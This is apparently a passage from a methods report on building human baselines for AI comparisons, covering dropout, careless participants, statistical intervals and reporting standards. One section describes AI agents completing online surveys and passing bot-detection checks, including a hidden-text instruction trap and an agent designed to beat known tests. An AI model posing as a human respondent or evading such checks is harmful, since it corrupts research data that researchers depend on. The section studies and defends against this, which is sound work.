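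Replacing people who leave restores the size of the group but not its composition. In the invented study, new recruits from the same population would leave at the same rates, so the final 100 would score 75%, like the original finishers. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) used a baseline of 480 people, 40 for each language, and replaced 39 people, some for incomplete answers and others for failed attention checks or odd response times. That number is small enough to limit the bias in the baseline.

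Replacing participants can also hide dropout. *Effects of pay rate and instructions on attrition in crowdsourcing research* (Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik, 2023) notes that Prolific, a website for recruiting participants, automatically offers a vacated place to someone new. One group in the study took 64 people to fill 40 places. If a paper reported only the final 40, it would look as if nobody had dropped out.

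Weighting is meant to restore the original mix of participants. If 30 of the 50 weak participants finish, each has a 60% probability of staying, so the researcher counts each finisher as 1/0.6 = 1.67 people. The 30 then count as 50, and the average returns to 70%. To do this, the researcher must collect some information about every participant before anyone drops out, such as their score on a short pretest.

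Weighting gives the correct average here only because the weak participants who left were as accurate as those who stayed. If the ones who left would have scored 30% instead of 50%, the true average would be 66%, but weighting would still give 70%.

Another method fills in a person's missing answers from their earlier ones, so someone who solved the first two of five puzzles and then left gets credit for all five. Medical researchers do something similar when they carry a patient's last measurement forward to the end of a trial. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, warns that the assumption behind this is rarely valid and that the method does not account for uncertainty.

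Bounds avoid such assumptions, but they can be too wide to support a conclusion. Researchers can get narrower bounds when they compare two groups of people. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) gave some people a briefing on strategy before they judged a set of claims. About 85% of them finished, compared with 92% in the other groups. The researchers assumed that the briefing could only discourage people from finishing, so everyone who finished with it would also have finished without it.

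On that assumption, the comparison group contains a few extra people who would have left if they had received the briefing. Removing that many of the group's highest scores gives one limit for the effect, and removing that many of its lowest scores instead gives the other. These limits, called Lee bounds, showed that dropout alone could not have reversed either of the study's two main comparisons. A researcher could use the same method to compare people with and without a search tool, but not to correct a single baseline.

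For most baselines, the best main figure is the average over all submitted answers, with the simple bounds beside it. Researchers who have a pretest can add a weighted estimate. All researchers should report how many people started, how many left and when. *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments* (Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate, 2023) checked 131 experimental articles in a specialist journal and found that 60% didn't mention dropout at all. Some survey companies deliver data only for people who finish, so researchers who use them have to ask in advance for the number who started.

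### Reducing dropout

The simplest way to keep participants is to give them less work. *H-ARC* cut its assignment from ten puzzles to five after the first 241 people to reduce dropout. The paper doesn't give separate dropout rates for the two versions, so the size of the effect is unknown. Shorter assignments also require more people. Collecting 4,000 answers takes 400 people at ten puzzles each and 800 at five. If the instructions take five minutes, the extra 400 people spend a total of 33 hours on them. Shorter sessions also provide less information about how tired people get, which matters if the baseline is for a job that lasts all day.

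Higher pay also reduces dropout. Ritchey and colleagues randomly assigned 225 people to advertised pay of $7.25 or $14.50 an hour for a two-part study lasting about half an hour. With minimal instructions, 44% of the lower-paid group dropped out, compared with 24% of the higher-paid group. If people who drop out are not paid, doubling the pay doubles the cost per person who finishes.

Pay might also change the baseline by making people try harder. Ritchey and colleagues found a weak link between pay and accuracy, but *Pay for performance, satisfaction and retention in longitudinal crowdsourced research* (Auer, Behrend and colleagues, 2021) found no substantial effect of pay on performance among 359 online workers.

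Warnings are cheaper, but the evidence for them is mixed. Zhou and Fishbach told people what the task involved, asked for their worker ID and explained how quitting harms research. In a five-minute survey, this cut dropout from about 50% to 20%. Ritchey and colleagues tried similar instructions in their longer study and found no significant effect. Warnings may also stop people who dislike the sound of the task from starting. This lowers the recorded dropout rate, but the group is still missing those people.

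Joe and Leif made people count vowels before the main task, hoping that careless participants would leave early. Far fewer people dropped out later, but the group writing about scarcity still lost many more people than the other group.

Walking out of a supervised, in-person session is awkward. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which tested people on a newer set of grid puzzles, held 90-minute sessions in a conference room with up to 34 participants at a time. It paid $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 for every task solved. The session payment alone was more than eleven times the $10 that *H-ARC* paid, and the room and staff added to the cost. Meeting in person also limits the study to people who can travel there.

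In any setting, the software should save each answer as soon as a person submits it. This takes almost no effort and preserves the answers of people who drop out. *Can Humans Detect AI?* collected about 2,000 judgments from its 315 sessions because it kept answers from unfinished sessions.

Researchers can also contact people who have left and offer them more money to finish, as Lo and colleagues suggest. In the invented study, suppose the researcher picks ten of the 20 dropouts at random, and all ten return and get 50% of their remaining questions right. The best estimate is then that 50 of the 100 missing answers would be correct, which brings the human score to (650 + 50) / 1,000 = 70%. If only the few most confident people return, the estimate will again be too high. Even if all ten return, they aren't taking quite the same test, because they have had a rest and are working for higher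 pay.

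## Distracted, careless and AI-assisted participants

People who finish a test may have answered without reading the questions, or gotten their answers from a chatbot. The researcher receives a full set of answers from each of them and has to decide which sets to count.

Careless answers usually lower the human baseline. Suppose 10% of people guess at random on four-option questions, while the other 90% try and score 80%. The guessers get 25% right, so the baseline is (0.9 × 80) + (0.1 × 25) = 74.5%. A system that scores 77% would beat this baseline by 2.5 points, although it scores 3 points lower than the people who tried.

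As with dropouts, the error is a share of people multiplied by a difference in accuracy. Here it is the share who guess multiplied by the gap between their accuracy and everyone else's, or 10% × (80 − 25) = 5.5 points. The error would be 3 points with two options per question and about 8 points with written answers, which guessers almost never get right.

### Detecting careless answers

The most common safeguard is an attention check, a question that anyone who reads it should get right, such as an instruction to pick a particular option. Someone who guesses among four options passes one check 25% of the time and two checks 6% of the time. In the example, removing everyone who fails a single check would raise the baseline from 74.5% to 78.5%, and adding a second check would raise it to 79.6%, assuming everyone who is trying passes.

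People who are trying sometimes fail attention checks. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), 493 people had to set two sliders to −20 and 33. Some reported that a slider might have moved after they submitted it, so the researchers accepted settings up to 2 points off, but still excluded 66 people. They excluded 52 for failing to recall, after the task, how accurate an AI model was. This question partly tests memory, and about one in six people who guessed would pass. By contrast, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) excluded only four of 424 people for failing attention checks. Its participants came from a pool with experience of evaluating AI models, but the difficulty of the checks probably also contributed to the large difference.

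Response times provide evidence of effort on every question. In 2005, Wise and Kong proposed response-time effort for computer-based tests. The researcher sets a minimum plausible time for each question and treats any faster answer as a rapid guess. Response-time effort is the share of a person's answers that are not rapid guesses. Someone who answers 17 of 20 questions at a plausible speed has a response-time effort of 0.85.

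Choosing the minimum response time is difficult because a person can name the capital of France in two seconds but can't read a long passage in ten. Researchers can test a threshold by checking the accuracy of the answers below it. On four-option questions, answers that are right about 25% of the time are probably guesses, but if they are right 60% of the time, the threshold flags people who knew the answer. Response times also can't reveal someone who waits a minute before guessing.

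Nguyen and colleagues had students judge whether AI systems' answers were correct. They noticed that some students worked properly at first and then picked answers at random to finish quickly, so they removed every answer that took less than five seconds. They kept these students' other answers because excluding the students entirely would have discarded good data.

Removing individual fast answers can inflate the baseline, however, because people often guess quickly on questions they know they can't answer. Suppose someone knows the answers to 16 of 20 four-option questions and guesses immediately on the other four. They can expect to get 17 right, or 85%. If the researcher removes the fast answers, their score becomes 100%. Leaving out these guesses has much the same effect as leaving out blanks.

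Other signs of carelessness are easy to record but hard to interpret:

- **Repeated answers.** Two people in the slider study were removed for giving four and eight identical answers in a row. Eight is much stronger evidence than four. In a 20-question test with four options and a randomly ordered answer key, someone who gets everything right has a 19% chance of giving the same letter at least four times in a row, but only about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so eight times.
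- **Loss of browser focus.** A web page can detect when a person switches to another window, but not why. *Cross-Centaur* (2026), a study of decisions in psychological tasks, dropped a person's data for a task if the window lost focus more than five times or the median response time was under 200 milliseconds. Someone could look up five answers, or rush through 40% of the questions, without breaking either rule. A person who uses a phone never leaves the window at all.
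- **Screen recording.** A recording shows which other windows a person opened, but it also misses the phone. Forty people working for 40 minutes each produce 27 hours of video for somebody to watch, and people who object to recording may not take part.

Researchers can also ask people afterwards how hard they tried. Some will exaggerate, and others will mistake a poor performance for a lack of effort. A single question at the end can't show which part of the test a participant rushed.

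### Removing anyone who misses one check

A strict exclusion rule can remove many attentive participants. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed online workers on two word-list tasks. In one, people chose the most positive word and labelled it positive or negative. In the other, they ranked the whole list and marked where the words changed from negative to positive.

The researchers admitted only graduates with English as their primary language and at least 1,000 previous submissions on Prolific. They turned away 22 people who failed checks in the instructions, which left 101. Each task included five easy word pairs, such as "happy" and "sad", and anyone who missed even one was removed from the analysis of that task. The last two rows of the table are calculated assuming that everyone was equally likely to miss each check.

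| | Choosing a word | Ranking the list |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 101 | 101 |
| People left after the one-miss rule | 83 | 63 |
| Miss rate per check that would explain this | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| People expected to remain if one miss were allowed | about 100 | about 94 |

The rule removed 38% of people from the ranking task, but that could have happened even if everyone was attentive and missed about one check in 11. At least 20 people passed all five checks on one task and missed one on the other, so general carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ranking gave people more ways to make a mistake. For example, when both words are negative, as with "terrified" and "worried", the dividing line has to go at one end of the list. Two of the five checks were the first two questions of the task, when people were still learning the interface.

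This study measured speed, so the exclusions didn't affect an accuracy baseline. In a test of accuracy, such exclusions would probably raise the human score, because people who fail easy checks are likely to get other easy questions wrong too.

Nobody applies such a rule to AI systems. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of the simple questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. If it were equally accurate on five easy checks and its mistakes were independent, it would miss at least one check 11% of the time. A researcher who removed people for one miss but kept all of the system's runs would compare the system's ordinary performance with that of people who passed every check.

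A better rule uses more checks and tolerates some mistakes. *Comparison-Based Framework for Psychophysics* (2019) included 20 questions with obvious answers in each online session and excluded sessions with more than 20% of them wrong, which removed seven of 60. Under this rule, someone who misses 9% of checks, as in the ranking task, would have a 3% chance of being excluded, and someone who guesses between two options would have a 0.6% chance of passing. Twenty checks add little to a session of 2,000 questions, as in that study, but would be a burden in a test of 50.

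### Why exclusion by score is circular

Removing participants because they scored badly raises the human baseline, whether or not they were careless. The baseline is supposed to measure how well people do, so a low score alone can't justify excluding someone.

Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, removed one of their 40 participants partly on this basis. They studied questions that require combining several facts, such as "Where was the 40th President of the United States born?" People first have to identify the president as Ronald Reagan and then find his birthplace. The participants, recruited through Prolific, answered 80.2% of such questions correctly when given the relevant paragraphs.

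All 40 people met the study's attention-check standard, but the researchers excluded one whose overall score was about two standard deviations below the mean. They said this person's answers did not make sense. They don't report setting a rule for such exclusions before the study.

If scores follow a bell curve, 2.3% of people fall more than two standard deviations below the mean even when everyone is trying. A group of 40 will have 0.9 such people on average, and a 60% chance of at least one. A score that low is therefore weak evidence of carelessness. Nonsensical answers are better evidence, particularly if somebody who can't see the scores judges the answers by a written standard.

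Excluding this person had little effect on the baseline. If they had answered every question wrong, the average for all 40 participants would have been (39 × 80.2) / 40 = 78.2%, so the exclusion added at most 2 points. A stricter cutoff would have raised the average more. For example, if honest scores average 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points, removing everyone below 70% raises the average to about 83%.

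Combining scores with attention checks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) rejected work from people who scored between 40% and 60% and passed fewer than 75% of the attention checks. Under a rule like this, whether a failed check matters still depends on the person's score.

A fairer rule excludes people based on their behaviour and is fixed before anyone sees the scores. For example, a researcher could exclude people who miss more than four of 20 checks, or who answer more than a tenth of the questions faster than anyone could read them. Fixing the rule in advance matters because a researcher who can try several time thresholds can choose the one that gives the gap they prefer. Nguyen and colleagues' five-second rule was based on behaviour, but they adopted it after seeing how the students had answered.

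Sometimes there is a good reason to change a rule. The slider study registered its methods in advance, but relaxed the slider check when people reported a fault. It stated the change and the reason, so readers can judge the decision. It could also have reported the results under the original rule.

### Whether lapses should count

Some researchers think careless answers belong in the baseline, because people lose concentration and a system's careless mistakes count against it. Excluding careless participants can also change which people the baseline represents. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study of reasoning about what other people think and know, deliberately used no attention checks. It cites evidence that such checks provoke some people into answering wrongly on purpose, and that removing those who fail leaves too few young and less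 educated people in the sample.

That study excluded only incomplete responses. Its participants also had less reason than most to lose interest, since each read one short story twice, judged a single statement about it true or false, and received $5 for about five minutes' work. A design like this reduces carelessness without excluding anyone. But with one answer per person, the researchers couldn't tell a guess from an honest mistake, and anyone who guessed had a 50% chance of being right.

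The opposing view is that results from bored, badly paid participants are weak evidence of human ability. Someone who clicks through 50 questions to collect $3 might read their own tax return carefully. Their guesses reflect the study's length and its pay, which may even have rewarded them for guessing quickly. A researcher could lower the baseline just by making the test duller.

In this dispute, mistakes by people who read the question are lumped together with wrong answers from people who never attempted it. In the multi-hop study, one of the most common errors was answering a different question from the one asked, such as giving a person's name instead of a date. The people who made these errors had passed the attention checks. Their errors should count, because a system loses credit for the same mistake.

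Answers from people who never tried are harder to classify, but they belong in the baseline if people would be just as inattentive in the situation the claim is about. A company that sends questions to anonymous online workers will get some random clicks and needs to know how much they lower accuracy. Random clicks are irrelevant to a claim that ordinary adults can't solve a puzzle, or that a system reads charts better than a nurse.

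Since no detection method separates the two kinds reliably, researchers should report the baseline both with everyone included and after applying exclusion rules fixed in advance. In the opening example, these figures are 74.5% and 80%, so the system's 77% beats the group as a whole but not the people who tried. If the system had scored 85%, it would beat both figures and the dispute would hardly matter. Reporting how many people each rule removed would also show whether one faulty check caused most of the exclusions.

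### How AI use changes the baseline

A participant who secretly uses AI isn't necessarily careless, but the researcher ends up measuring the wrong thing. If a share s of people submit an AI model's answers, the baseline becomes

(1 − s) × people's accuracy + s × the model's accuracy.

When participants copy answers from the system being tested, the measured gap moves towards zero, whether the system or people are more accurate. Suppose people score 70% on their own and 20% of participants copy the system's answers. If the system scores 90%, the human baseline rises to 74%, and the gap (system minus human) shrinks from +20 to +16 percentage points. If the system scores 50%, the baseline falls to 66%, and the gap moves from −20 to −16 points.

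Participants who use AI distort a human baseline most on questions that are hard for people and easy for AI. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34% on the science questions in GPQA. If a fifth of a similar group copied their answers from a model that was 95% accurate, the baseline would rise to 46%.

Carelessness and AI use can also hide each other. Suppose 70% of participants work honestly and score 70%, 10% guess among four options, and 20% use a model that scores 90%. The overall baseline is 49 + 2.5 + 18 = 69.5%, almost exactly the honest figure. If attention checks remove all the guessers but none of the AI users, the baseline rises to 74.4%. A system that scores 72% would be 2 points ahead of the honest participants, but 2.4 points behind this "cleaned" baseline. (Participants can use a better model than the one being tested.)

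Attention checks are a poor defence against AI use. Researchers designed them to catch inattention and misunderstanding, but language models are good at following complex instructions (*How online studies must increase their defences against AI*).

### Measuring AI use

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% had used a language model. The study was small and used a writing task, and copying a summary from a model saves much more effort than copying a multiple-choice answer.

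*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that an AI agent could complete surveys without a human participant. The agent passed 99.8% of data-quality checks in 6,000 trials. The checks included logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleths", questions that AI models can answer but most people can't, so a correct answer indicates that the respondent is an AI.

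The experiment showed that an agent could pass, but didn't measure how many agents were taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood failed to distinguish three things: people who use AI to help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them a link, and agents that operate inside a recruitment company's system with no human involved. The last kind would have to build a believable account history and evade the company's monitoring, and Westwood didn't test whether an agent could do either. The distinction is sound, although one author works for Prolific and another used to advise it, which gives them an interest in the conclusion.

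*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements so far. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were unusable because more than 16% of the people failed them. The researchers kept five tests that people rarely failed and agents often did. One checked for unnatural typing, and another for correct answers to a reverse shibboleth, a question that AI can answer but most people can't. Two checked whether the respondent followed instructions in transparent text that only a machine would read. The fifth checked for a low score on reCAPTCHA, a standard tool for spotting bots.

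The table shows how many respondents failed at least one of the five. The third column estimates the share of agents, assuming that every agent fails and that genuine online participants fail as often as the people tested in person. The last column applies that share to an invented test on which people score 70% and agents 90%.

| Source of participants | Failed a test (%) | Estimated agents (%) | Rise in baseline (points) |
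|---|---|---|---|
| In person | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Prolific | 6.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Verasight | 8.6 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8 | 8.6 | 1.7 |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8 | 9.6 | 1.9 |
| Clickworker | 14.3 | 12.2 | 2.4 |
| Qualtrics | 19.6 | 17.6 | 3.5 |
| Mechanical Turk, through CloudResearch | 41.0 | 39.5 | 7.9 |

The choice of platform could therefore change a baseline by several points. Some who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers, so the third column may overstate the number of agents. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could also be due to chance.

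The true figures could be higher if some agents went undetected, but there were probably few of them. All six agents built by experts who hadn't seen the survey failed the tests. A seventh, whose designer knew the tests and could practise on them, was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, more than the $1 participants earned.

A study by another group found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI, but about 16% of 400 responses from a thirteenth. Two of its authors work for Prolific, although an outside researcher described the analysis as rigorous. In both studies, one source was much worse than the rest, so an industry-wide average would do little to help a researcher choose where to recruit.

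Neither result rules out widespread AI assistance. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may miss people who use AI to improve their own answers. In a Prolific pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of people copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. A person who copies a question into a chatbot and types out the answer by hand may still pass a test for AI agents.

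Ordinary fraud is also a problem. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online groups that trade advice on getting into paid surveys. Leib Litman, who investigated these groups, found that some apparent bots were people abroad who spoke little English. Such people would lower a baseline for native speakers, and someone who lies about having a doctorate would make an expert baseline less accurate.

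### Preventing AI use

The simplest measures are to ask people not to use AI and to make it inconvenient. In a 2025 study, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that about 30% of workers used a language model for a summarizing task. Asking them not to and adding obstacles, such as disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* also disabled copying and pasting for its human baseline, but this can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

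A reverse shibboleth treats a correct answer to a very hard question as evidence of AI use, so in a difficult test, such as one of expert chemistry, it could remove the best chemists. Like excluding low scorers, this would select participants by score. The shibboleth questions should therefore come from a subject unrelated to the test, and the researcher should first try them on similar people under supervision. Zhang and colleagues also recommend varying the detection tests, because the only agent they never detected was built with full knowledge of how the tests worked.

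The most direct defence is a supervised session, where an invigilator can check participants' identities, lock their browsers and ask them to put their phones away. Supervision costs more and limits who can attend. It may also make people try harder, which is useful if the baseline is meant to measure human ability, but not if it is meant to measure how online workers normally behave.

Researchers who can't supervise everyone could randomly assign a smaller group to supervised sessions. Suppose the supervised group scores 70%, the online group scores 76%, and the AI models that participants are likely to use score 90%. If AI use is the only difference between the groups, about (76 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 30% of the online answers came from AI. Careless online participants would make this estimate too low, so researchers should also compare response times and attention checks. Even without a precise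 estimate, a large difference between the groups' scores would be a reason to use the supervised score as the baseline for unaided people.

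## Sample size, uncertainty and a written protocol

Even without careless or AI-assisted participants, a baseline score would vary with the people and questions chosen. By chance, four volunteers might be unusually good at searching the web, or 60 questions drawn from a large pool might be unusually hard. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true score in 95% of repeated studies.

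### Which people and which questions

Suppose P people each answer the same Q questions. The score on any one answer depends on how able the person is, how hard the question is, and a remainder that covers lucky guesses and slips. Averaging over P people shrinks the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) due to ability by a factor of P. Averaging over Q questions does the same for difficulty, and the remainder shrinks fastest because every answer has its own. The variance of the human baseline is therefore roughly

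person variance / P + question variance / Q + residual variance / (P × Q).

In a hypothetical test, people average 70%. Their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, so the person variance is 10² = 100. Question difficulty varies more, with a standard deviation of 25 points and a variance of 625. Right-or-wrong answers that average 70% have a total variance of 70 × 30 = 2,100, which leaves 1,375 for the residual. The standard error is the square root of the formula's result, and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. The table shows this margin on each side in percentage points.

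| | 60 questions | 200 questions | 2,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 people | ±12.6 | ±10.7 | ±9.9 |
| 40 people | ±7.2 | ±4.7 | ±3.3 |
| 400 people | ±6.4 | ±3.6 | ±1.5 |

Adding questions can't make up for having only four people. Going from 200 questions to 2,000 adds 7,200 answers but narrows the margin by less than a point. Even with unlimited questions it would be ±9.8, because the first term stays at 100/4 = 25. Forty people answering 200 questions also produce 8,000 answers, and their margin is ±4.7. (The top row is optimistic. A researcher who has to estimate the person variance from only four scores should use about 3.2 standard errors instead of 1.96, which turns ±9.8 into ±16.)

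Not everyone has to answer every question. If 100 people each answer ten of the 200 questions, and every question goes to five people, the first two terms are still divided by 100 and 200, and the residual is divided by the 1,000 answers collected.

The question term belongs in the formula only if the claim goes beyond the questions in the test. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a report on the statistics of AI evaluation. Its summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The interval is wider for the universe, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark without differing clearly on similar questions in general. Most claims about people and AI systems concern the universe, since few readers care only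 about the particular questions tested.

### The same questions for both sides

People and the AI system should answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain many hard questions, both scores will tend to fall, and the gap between them will change less than either score. The variance of the gap is the sum of the variances of the two scores minus twice their covariance, which measures how much people and the system find the same questions hard. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives this formula for two AI models, and it also works for comparing a system with people.

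When both sides vary equally from question to question, with a correlation of 0.5, sharing the questions halves the part of the gap's variance that comes from difficulty. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, but the formula gives a half.)

Suppose a system averages 75% over five runs on 200 questions, and the questions vary in difficulty as much for it as for the people in the invented test. With 40 people, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is ±6.3 points if the system and the people answer different questions, and ±5.2 if they answer the same ones. With four people, using the same questions reduces the margin only from ±11.5 to ±10.9, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from which people were sampled.

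The saving could be smaller than this in practice. NIST estimated how hard each GPQA Diamond question was for 22 leading models and found that these estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' difficulty labels. Either people and models find different questions hard, or the writers judged difficulty badly. In the Dutch word puzzles discussed earlier, though, the model did better on the puzzles that more people solved. If human and model accuracy are uncorrelated across questions, giving both the same questions doesn't narrow the interval, but it still prevents one side from getting an easier test.

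Running the system several times also helps, and costs much less than recruiting more people. Under Miller's assumptions (with the corrected saving), researchers comparing two models on a 198-question test would have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap of about 13 points if each model answered every question once, or about 7 points if each answered every question ten times.

### Intervals for the Korean trial

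In the Korean web-search trial, four people answered 9 of 60 questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 26. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a share p of n answers is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which can be badly wrong on samples this small. On the human-written half of the trial, where people solved 1 question of 30, the interval runs from −3% to 10%, although accuracy can't be negative. The interval would have had zero width if they had solved none of the 30.

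Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook interval on simulated results. With 100 questions, intervals that should have captured the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

This gives 8% to 26% for 9 of 60, 32% to 56% for 26 of 60, and 1% to 17% for 1 of 30.

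These intervals assume 60 independent answers, but the human answers came from only four people. If they shared the questions equally, each person gave 15 answers, and one unusually good searcher would have raised the score on a quarter of the test. If people's true scores on such questions have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the 60 answers carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the interval for people widens to about 6% to 32%.

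The trial's results can't show whether 10 points is the right figure. Each question went to only one person, so a high score could reflect easy questions or skill at searching. Giving each question to at least two people, in different combinations, would have separated the two explanations.

Grouped answers cause the same problem for AI systems. Miller analysed real results on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and correcting for shared passages raised it to 1.34 points. The mistake seems to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. Miller's correction isn't reliable for a four-person baseline, however, because Bowyer and colleagues found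 that it also gives intervals that are too narrow when there is little data.

GPT-5.5's lead was 28 points, with a margin of error of about ±15 points if the two scores are treated as unrelated. The researchers could have used the result for each question to calculate a paired margin, which would be ±11 if GPT-5.5 solved all nine of the questions that people solved and ±18 if it solved none of them. Adding the assumed differences between people to the ±18 case gives ±20, which puts the lead between 8 and 49 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.5 was ahead under the trial's conditions, but poor evidence of the size of its lead.

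### What to report

Readers can make calculations like these only if researchers publish enough detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has three criteria for human baselines, each with a minimum level and a higher level for full credit.

| | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number of people and their qualifications, including the exact field of any experts | How they were recruited, and any likely bias, such as taking all the experts from one research group |
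| Results | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, a reason for the choice of statistics, and differences from the AI system's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent on a typical question, and problems such as poor motivation |

The details have to appear in the developer's own report, even if another organization tested the people. A developer with no human baseline must explain why and offer another point of comparison, such as thresholds set by an expert panel. Under a separate criterion, the developer reports what results would have changed its conclusion and whether it registered this in advance.

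The three criteria don't directly require a report to give the number of dropouts, time-outs or excluded participants, so it could get full credit even if its baseline left out a third of the people who started.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who helped write the standard, later used it in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* to check the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, including eight that were fully met, and no report met the other seven. The best-documented single test in each report at least partly met fewer of the criteria that applied to it: 11 of 20 for o3, 11 of 23 for Claude and five of 19 for Gemini. No developer stated concretely what results would have overturned its report's conclusions.

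The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores to its six tests, the model scored higher than experts on three and plausibly matched them on the rest. As they point out, one of those comparisons was mismatched. On a virology test, the experts had to select every correct option, while Gemini had to choose only one. This matters because o3 scored 59% on the choose-one version and 44% on the harder, select-all version.

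These findings cover three reports that were more detailed than most at the time, and the ratings involved judgment. The findings are also more than a year old, so they don't show what developers report now.

### Frameworks and official guidance

STREAM covers reporting, so a badly designed study can still score well on it. Cowley and colleagues offer three principles for design: allowing for differences between human and machine thinking, giving both sides matching questions, and following good practice from psychology. The last includes ethical review, a pilot study, a random order of questions for each person, and asking people afterwards how hard they found the task.

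The researchers tried the principles on a task in which people and an image classifier sorted computer-generated objects into groups. They invented the objects so that people couldn't draw on past experience, and blurred reminders of earlier examples reduced memory load. The study used 200 trials with 50 responses to each, and about 10% of the trials were checks. After quality checks, 134 people remained. The researchers set pay at roughly $15 an hour, based on completion times from the pilot.

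On hard trials, the classifier beat people by about 8 points when it had five examples of a group, but trailed them by about 34 when it had one. An average over both conditions would have hidden this reversal. The published intervals are less reliable than the scores. People scored 71.9% on hard trials with five examples, with an interval of 71.4% to 72.4%, or ±0.5 points. If people's true scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, a sample of 134 people would give an interval of at least ±1.7 points, so the calculation probably treated answers from the same person as independent.

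Official guidance from 2026 says more about testing AI systems than about testing people. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the US, the UK, Japan and the EU, builds on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. That document says human baselines should be validated and "statistically robust", but doesn't say how many people that takes.

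Some of the network's advice on AI systems also applies to the people they are compared with. It recommends a power analysis, which calculates how many questions a study needs to detect a gap of a given size. It also describes preregistration as best practice, which means fixing the research approach before collecting data. Evaluators should adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report scores on another. The same rule should apply to the instructions for people, because a researcher who rewrites those instructions after seeing the scored answers can raise the baseline.

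### A protocol for a 200-question web-search test

The protocol below is for an invented benchmark of 200 questions with short written answers that people can find online. The researchers draw the questions at random from a larger pool, without looking at anyone's answers, and set aside another 20 for practice and piloting. They publish the protocol before the first participant starts and report any later change and the reason for it.

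| Item | Rule |
|---|---|
| Claim | On questions of this kind, the system is more accurate than a typical US adult who has 15 minutes and ordinary web search. |
| Population | 100 US adults who are fluent in English, with shares by age, sex and education within 5 points of the census. |
| Questions per person | Ten, in random order. Each question goes to five people. |
| Pilot | Ten other people try ten of the spare questions. The researchers rewrite any instruction that two or more misunderstand. |
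| Practice | Two spare questions, unscored, with worked answers. The system's prompt includes both. |
| People's tools | Any search engine or website, in a supervised room with phones locked away. The browser blocks chatbots, AI-written search summaries and pages about the benchmark. |
| System's conditions | Its normal search tool, with pages about the benchmark blocked. Five separate runs per question, one answer per run, and at most $10 per run. Prompts are tuned only on spare questions. |
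| Time limit | 15 minutes per question. People can change their answer until time is up, and only then does the next question open. |
| Pay | $100 for a visit of 3 hours 20 minutes, plus $2 per correct answer. |
| Scoring | Two graders who don't know whose answer they are reading. A third settles disagreements. The graders recheck the key for all 200 questions, and any correction or removal applies to both sides. |
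| Main measure | The system's average accuracy over five runs minus people's accuracy on the questions they opened, with a 95% interval that allows for differences between people and between questions. |
| Time-outs | Whatever is in the answer box at 15 minutes counts. A blank scores zero, and a warning at 14 minutes asks for a best guess. A system run that ends without an answer also scores zero. |
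| Dropouts | No replacements. The question on which someone leaves scores zero, unless a technical fault or emergency caused it. Questions they never opened count as missing. |
| Inattention | Four easy checks, such as copying the title of a linked page. Anyone who misses three or more is excluded from the main result. |
| Publication | One row per assigned question, with the answer, score, active time and reason for any blank. |

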